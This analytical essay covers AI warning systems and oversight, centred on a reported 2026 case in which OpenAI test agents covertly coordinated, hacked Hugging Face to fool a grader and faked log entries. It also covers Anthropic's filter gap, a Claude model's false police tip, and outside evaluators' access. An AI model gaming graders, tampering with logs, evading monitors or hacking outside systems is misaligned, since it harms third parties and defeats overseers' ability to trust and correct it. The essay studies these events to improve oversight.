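But "infrastructure fault" understates what the responders knew. The 27 June responders knew that agents were behind the activity, and the 5 July responders knew that somebody had seized control of a server. More likely, they accepted that agents had done it but saw the security hole as the problem, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for holes.

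Even without any such belief, poor communication could explain the decision to resume tests on 7 July, because the leaders lacked a vital fact. It can't explain the decision to let the test run on 27 June, because the people who made that decision had just found the message board. To learn what those people thought of it, investigators would need the messages and notes they wrote that day, which OpenAI has not published.

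Haste may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The employees were anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. Their warning was about weak monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that any executive knew about the message board.

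### The monitors that were not running

The agents' written reasoning was the clearest evidence of what they were doing. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went ahead. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had automated monitors that read such reasoning. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company had also left out the safeguards it gives its public products so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. That made sense for the measurement, but it meant that the most dangerous tests had the least supervision. The lack of alerts was no more reassuring than the lack of warnings from Israeli listening devices in 1973.

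OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents described their plans openly, but it is biased in OpenAI's favor because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident. OpenAI does not say how many harmless tests the same monitors would have interrupted.

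### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI seems undecided about whether it should have responded earlier. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

A fair judgment of OpenAI's response depends on how many similar alerts led to no break-in, and OpenAI has not released that number. Suppose hacking tests set off 30 network alerts a month, and one alert a year leads to a real break-in. Staff who stopped a test for every alert would stop about 360 tests to prevent one break-in, and they would soon be under pressure to let tests continue.

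The comparison for 27 June should be limited to how often agents in a hacking test had built a secret message board and used it to move through the network, and how often this had ended harmlessly. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication was fairly steady, while the more serious kind rose sharply. Employees who had seen the mild kind lead to nothing may have grown used to it. That would make their calm understandable, but it also suggests that somebody should have been measuring severity.

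The argument that the warnings are clear only in hindsight is strongest for late May, when a team had seen one agent on the message board and some stray internet access. It is weakest for 5 July. By then responders had proof of a serious compromise, and the company had received three signals about the same service in roughly six weeks. Anyone who had seen all three would have had good reason to keep the tests off for longer.

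### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved, and their three investigators worked at the company for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by the end of 13 July. That is roughly 14,000 a day, yet OpenAI's timeline records no alarm. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

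The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped its data would show them how to fool an automated grader. Many people had assumed they were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of setting up the board. They believed the grader would also check whether they had earned the answers honestly, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

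A warning office should worry most about the agents' attempts to tamper with records. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs contained faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the grader, not human reviewers, but a person reading the logs later would see the same fakes. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and her colleagues found faked entries in the logs OpenAI gave them and could not rule out subtler ones.

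### The limits of the inquiry

The inquiry could not explain why OpenAI missed the warnings, because OpenAI had set its scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but the scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had carried out its own investigation. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the early warnings.

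Wijk and colleagues describe other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and let them print only thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. They say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they mark it. Because there were more than a thousand very long logs to read, they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their findings.

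*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. WIRED thought OpenAI's report raised more questions than it answered.

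The investigators, however, call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI was under no obligation to let them in, and it twice invited them back with more data when they pointed out gaps. They are right about its value for studying how AI agents behave. But it had a basic defect as an examination of a failed warning system, because OpenAI had missed the warnings and decided that nobody outside would ask why. State officials may do better. According to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

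### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new rules address the point at which each warning stalled. The company is writing a list, graded by severity, of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents, so the message board would count as a warning sign. The rules will also specify which teams must join a response, who may stop a test and who must approve its restart. OpenAI now requires monitors that read the models' reasoning for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

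If the first alert on 19 July had triggered OpenAI's 30-minute limit for proving an alert false, the tests would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The limit might have helped less on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation for that alert and, in a hurry, could have mistaken it for proof that the alarm was false. The list of behaviours guards against this mistake better, because responders would have to escalate a message board whatever the explanation.

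Both measures depend on someone having anticipated the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can misbehave in new ways that fit neither its safety nor its security categories, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

### A quieter case at Anthropic

After the break-in became public, other developers reviewed their own records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. In October, Anthropic added a list of unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July.

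The police site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The false tip did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face and took much longer to come to light, and the two facts are probably related. In the attack, OpenAI's agents crashed a server, set off alarms and broke into a company whose security staff investigated. A single web form submission leaves little trace, and the only outsiders who received the tip had good reason to discard it. Conspicuous incidents are therefore likely to be overrepresented among those that companies have disclosed. If an agent commits a small violation on a site that nobody at the company is watching, it may not appear in any count.

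## How can an AI warning system be made to test its own assumptions?

A warning office can't work without assumptions, but it can find out early when one of them has failed. The cases of Israel, Iraq and OpenAI suggest a design with six parts: a written list of assumptions, several explanations for each alarm, more than one reader for each report, critics who believe what they say, scored forecasts, and actions agreed in advance. Experiments support some of these parts, but only case histories support the others. AI companies already have partial versions of most of them.

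### Write the premises down

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons questions had been off for eleven months in conversations with its contractors. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) puts the total at 133 million exchanges, about 400,000 a day. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it downgraded a reassuring verdict from February. A daily count of the conversations the filters examined would have been zero for those conversations.

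Anthropic's staff presumably took for granted that the filters covered everything. A list of premises makes someone responsible for checking assumptions like this one. Each premise needs an owner and an observation that would show it to be false. A company that tests AI agents might start its list like this.

| Premise | Owner | Observation that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents can't reach the internet | Head of test infrastructure | Any outside connection from a test network |
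| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | Lead researcher on the tests | Text from one run turning up in another |
| The filters examine all traffic | Head of safeguards | A busy channel with no checks in a day |
| A monitor would catch an agent that broke its limits | Someone outside the monitoring team | A planted violation that raises no alarm |

Testing the last premise requires planting a violation, because a monitor may raise no alerts either when nothing is wrong or when it isn't running. METR has run tests of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and in the autumn a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both tests revealed new weaknesses.

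Case histories can show what went wrong, but they are weak evidence that a list of assumptions would have prevented it. Israeli analysts in 1973 had stated their premise about Egyptian bombers, but no rule required anyone to drop it when an agent reported that Sadat had changed his plan. Biosecurity experts surveyed in early 2025 said what would raise their estimate, but nobody was assigned to hold a later panel to that answer. Specifying what observation would cancel each assumption, and who is responsible for acting on it, probably matters more than listing the assumptions.

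Anthropic comes close to having such a list. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". That claim most resembles the Israeli mistake of 1973, because it means that no important route to disaster is missing. A serious incident by a route Anthropic had left out would disprove it.

### One alarm, several explanations

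Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent on an isolated network, and the agent reaches the internet. Staff think of three explanations: someone set up the test wrongly, an outside intruder is using the machine, or the agent is gaming its task by looking for a way to score well without doing the work. Based on past incidents, they judge a setup mistake to be by far the most likely. Then they find matching notes in separate runs that should have had no contact with each other. The figures in the table are invented.

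| | Faulty settings | Outside intruder | Agent gaming its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of matching notes | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Cases with matching notes, out of 1,000 incidents | 14 | 5 | 80 |
| Probability after the notes | 14% | 5% | 81% |

Of the 1,000 incidents, faulty settings would cause 700, and 14 of those would involve matching notes. Agents gaming their tasks would cause 200, and 80 of those would involve matching notes. Finding the notes therefore raises the probability that the agent is gaming its task from 20% to 81%.

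One good reason to write these numbers down is that anyone can then dispute them. Suppose a colleague started out much surer of faulty settings, at 90%, with 5% for each of the other explanations. Given the notes, she should now put faulty settings at 44%, an intruder at 6% and a gaming agent at 49%. She and the rest of the staff would still disagree about the probabilities, but all of them should now think that an intruder or a gaming agent is more likely than faulty settings.

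One flaw in the table is that its three explanations add up to 100%, so no amount of evidence could lead staff to a fourth. People rarely notice this kind of omission. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people saw a version that left out several major reasons. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full diagram, they should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%.

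Staff can allow for explanations nobody has thought of by reserving, say, 5% for "none of these" and shrinking the other probabilities to fit. Nobody can know how likely the notes would be under such an explanation, so suppose staff use 10% as a convention. The reserve then lowers the probability of a gaming agent after the notes only from 81% to 77%.

But suppose staff then discover that the notes are older than any of the runs. If the chance of that is one in 200 under each listed explanation and one in ten under an unlisted one, the probability of "none of these" rises from 5% to just over half. Staff should then stop arguing about the three explanations and look for another. It might be harmless. For example, an employee might have left the notes there for an experiment and forgotten them.

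Tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) give no reason to expect that filling in a table will improve people's judgment, but this table makes staff record how often each explanation has been right before.

### When should staff stop the run?

To act on a probability, staff also need a threshold. Let p be the probability of serious harm if the run continues, L the loss that a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution. Letting the run continue causes an average loss of p × L, and the precaution costs C, so staff should act when p is greater than C / L. If stopping a run costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, they should stop it whenever the probability of harm is above 2%.

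The chance of serious harm is lower than the probability of a worrying explanation, since most agents that game their tasks hurt nobody. Suppose one case in 20 ends in serious harm if the cause is an intruder or a gaming agent, and none does if the cause is faulty settings. Before staff find the notes, the chance of harm is 5% of 30%, or 1.5%, and they could reasonably let the run continue. Afterwards it is 5% of 86%, or 4.3%, and they should stop it. The colleague who was 90% sure of faulty settings gets 2.8%, so she should agree to stop it even if the group still disagrees about the cause.

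Precautions that involve smaller losses have lower thresholds. If cutting the network's outside connection loses a tenth of a unit and prevents the same harm, staff should do it at any probability above 0.2%, which in this case means as soon as the agent gets out.

The loss, L, has to include other people's losses. If 30 of the 50 units of loss would fall on outside companies and the developer counts only its own 20, its threshold rises from 2% to 5%, and it lets the run continue at 4.3%. Hugging Face bore much of the damage from OpenAI's hacking tests but had no say in OpenAI's decisions about them. A regulator or an outside reviewer could usefully ask a developer how it arrived at L.

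Staff should agree on these figures, and on who may stop and restart a run, before anything happens. Otherwise, an engineer who gets an alert at night will have to weigh a delayed release against an uncertain danger while colleagues wait for an answer. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for proving an alert false is one such rule. The arithmetic needs no experiment, but C and L are guesses. The evidence that prior agreement makes people act sooner comes from cases like OpenAI's hurried planning over its Astra model.

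### Two readers and a sincere critic

Staff who know only that the agent reached the internet still think faulty settings are 70% likely. A single message about the notes would lower their estimate to 14%. The people leading OpenAI's response on 5 July never got that message, although colleagues had known about the agents' message board for weeks.

Reports of unexpected behaviour should go automatically to at least two groups with different managers, such as security staff and researchers who study how models behave. Security staff will want to know which vulnerability the agent exploited, and researchers what in its training led it to look for one. Israel's intelligence failure in 1973, when it relied on a single assessor, supports this approach well. But groups that share sources and premises can all be wrong together, as in Israel's 2023 failure.

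The experiments on dissent most firmly support the next part of the design, which is to include sincere critics, because they made groups search more widely than appointed critics did. Critics also need the raw data. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the danger from automated research to be very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR's first review (2026), published alongside the risk report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

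With 16 people, one answer changes the result by six percentage points. Even a unanimous "no" would have been weak evidence, because 16 randomly chosen employees could all say no even if one in six of the whole staff would have said yes. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

METR published its original criticisms together with an updated review, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A right to a written answer could work similarly. The critic would write, the company would change its text or explain why not, and readers could see both. An answer is worth little if it concedes a point without acting on it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic's August report several times accepted versions of his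 objections without altering its conclusions. The company should also have to say what finding would have changed its mind.

### Score the ordinary forecasts

Forecasting tournaments provide good evidence that people can learn to judge probabilities better, and a developer has plenty of small events to practise on. Suppose staff estimate a 5% chance each week that some test agent will make an outside connection without permission. After 40 weeks, they should have seen about two such weeks. If the 5% estimate were right, they would see eight or more less than once in a thousand times, so a count of eight means the owner of the premise about isolation needs to re-examine it.

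Anthropic already makes forecasts that an outside evaluator could score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's account of the data it received, which included forecasts of a future model's results. The evaluator could keep a dated copy of each forecast and publish the scores once the results are no longer sensitive. A team that regularly gets its own models' results wrong should have less trust in its own reassurances.

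### What Anthropic's reviewers found

Anthropic has an internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, that looks for ways the company's safety methods and arguments could fail. The team reviewed a trial risk report in 2025, and Anthropic published the team's review beside one by METR. METR saw an unredacted draft of the internal review. In March, METR saw another draft, along with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report on sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model (METR, 2026).

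Letting an outside reviewer read the internal critic's draft is a good arrangement, because a company would find it awkward to soften a criticism that METR had already seen. The internal team knows the models far better than an outsider could. But its members work for the company they criticise, and a published review doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Anthropic could show that by publishing what its managers concluded before and after the team's review.

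Outside evaluators' access to Anthropic has improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms, under which the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and the company could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. Under the new terms, described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives a METR team access much like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six evaluators are involved and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

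The new access soon revealed a problem. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

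METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2x by October, with a range from 1.3x to 3x.

The measurement was too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, yet the public wording depended on which side of the threshold the estimate fell. Anthropic could have published a probability instead. If it had reported, for example, a 40% chance that it had crossed the threshold, readers could have applied the cost rule themselves, whereas "not yet" gave them no reason to prepare.

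Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes their conclusion more persuasive, because they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the outside review hastened the announcement.

METR published its review 12 weeks after the August report came out and 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If capabilities were growing twice as fast as before, 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 used to. Reviewers who start only when a report is finished will therefore fall further behind as progress speeds up. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test a model shortly before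 release, but a model can do serious damage inside a company long before then.

Redaction is the other weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's reading of evidence on which experts could reasonably disagree.

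*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes.

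Gyges is right about authority. The complaint about independence is harder to judge, because METR has twice published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and we can't know what a less friendly reviewer would have written. Anthropic could let an evaluator without such friendships examine the same data. If the two evaluators agreed, METR's ties to Anthropic would matter much less.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

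OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the terms fell well short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

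Apollo Research's assignment fits the design best because an outside examiner tests written premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

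All four claims concern a model that works against its makers, so nobody on the Apollo team is assigned to look for other dangers that OpenAI has overlooked. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for failures that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than a critic's.

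NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The assessors also have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. An employee who had seen the agents' message board in June and wanted to tell an outsider could not have done so without the company knowing, and many would have kept quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

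Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce, which will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. These rights are useful because readers could see from a long list of refusals on one subject where to press for more information, though a company with nothing to hide will sometimes refuse a request for ordinary commercial reasons.

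Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about that model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee has some power to act on the findings, though it may choose not to.

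### Finding the cause afterwards

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI worked out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did and interview staff. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner.

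Investigators could learn much more about OpenAI's agents from an inquiry like this than from the six-day one in August. To find out why a warning failed, they would also need to learn what staff thought they were seeing at the time. They should do the same for a sample of alarms that came to nothing, to see how unusual the ignored signs were.

### Will people stop listening?

The cost rule guarantees false alarms. Staff who stop runs when the probability of harm is just over 2% will stop about 49 harmless runs for every dangerous one, and each stop will have been the right decision. But people may start to ignore alarms that are usually false, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

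Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on alarm fatigue, because most are false alarms and people who ignore a real one may die. A 2009 paper by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Alarm fatigue is therefore real and harmful, though far from total.

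An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington suggests that warnings may work better if they include probabilities. Participants used computer advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both. An engineer who reads "4% chance of serious harm, against a limit of 2%" knows why the alarm went off and is not surprised when nothing happens.

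AI staff may tire of alarms faster than the volunteers who salted imaginary roads, because the volunteers had no release date to meet. A developer can reduce the strain by automating the least disruptive precautions, such as cutting a network connection, so that they happen whether or not anyone believes the alarm. Somebody should also record what caused each alarm and call it false only after finding an innocent cause. Israeli officers had filed an earlier activation of SIM cards in Gaza as harmless, but it may have been part of real preparations.

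### Cost, secrecy and reluctant leaders

Most of the design takes little time. A METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and a list of premises takes a few afternoons. Stopping runs is a much larger burden, especially for a company that fears its rivals will use the delay, but C in the rule already includes that delay. A company that thinks C understates the harm of a day's pause can write down a larger figure, and its board and outside reviewers can then judge whether that figure is believable.

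The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, since details of how a model escaped its limits, or how a company trains so quickly, could help attackers and competitors. The best answer so far is to let a body with power over the company see everything, as the OpenAI committee will, and to give the public the conclusions and a list of what was left out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face wants repeatable tests as well as access. If a second team can rerun a test and get the same result, the public has to take less on trust.

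Critics can also become less effective over time. Readers learned to discount Israel's review office, and embedded assessors may come to share their colleagues' assumptions. Rotating critics every year or two would help, as would having a manager occasionally slip a false premise into a draft to see whether they find it.

No procedure can make leaders want bad news, as the two OpenAI employees learned when they wrote to executives about weak monitoring. Optional rights may also go unused. For example, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say over the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

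Defaults work better on people who would rather not decide. If a run stops automatically when the probability of harm passes the agreed limit, and continues only when a named executive signs an order, it stays stopped if a leader ignores the warning. In October 1973, Zeira kept Israel's listening devices off by refusing each request to switch them on. If they had come on automatically when Egypt massed its army, he would have had to order them off and tell Dayan and Elazar why.
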